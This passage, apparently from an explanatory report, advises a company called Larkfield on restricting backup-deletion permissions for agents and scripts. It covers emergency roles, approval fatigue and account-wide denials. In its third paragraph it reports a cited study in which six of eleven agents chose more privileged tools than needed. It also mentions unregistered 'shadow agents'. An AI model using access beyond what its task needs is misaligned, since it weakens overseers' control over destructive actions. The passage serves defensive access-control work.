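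The cuts shouldn't stop engineers from restoring a database in an emergency, because restoring means reading a backup and creating something new, and neither requires permission to delete backups. Some repairs do require that permission, for example when a backup contains personal data that the company must erase. For those cases, Larkfield can keep an emergency role that a person opens for an hour with a passkey and a second person's approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose that borrowed permissions end automatically, which would prevent the emergency role from becoming an everyday one. The team should rehearse using the role, because an engineer who can't open it during an emergency will probably ask for a permanent exception afterward.

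Approval requests lose their value if people stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who says yes that often is likely to miss one that should be refused. Surapani and colleagues want companies to reserve such requests for actions with serious consequences, and to show which sources influenced each one. Closing the paths also helps, because if programs can't delete backups early, the few requests that remain are unusual enough to attract attention.

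The most serious objection is that a review goes out of date. Next month the service desk may automate another type of ticket, or a developer may connect a new tool server. New automation often has too much access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents may also use extra access unnecessarily. In another study they cite, covering 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewing approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, but that doesn't help with what they call shadow agents, which nobody has registered.

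For this reason, Larkfield should block these paths with a single denial that covers the whole production account and exempts only named human roles, instead of editing the deployment role, the tool server's account and the ticket script's account one by one. The denial would then prevent any new deputy, and any role that the deployment role creates, from deleting a snapshot or the key from the day it is created. The backup account needs a similar denial, and no production role should be able to change either denial. The list of exceptions would then be the weak point, so the reviewer should repeat the backward search whenever somebody adds a role to it.
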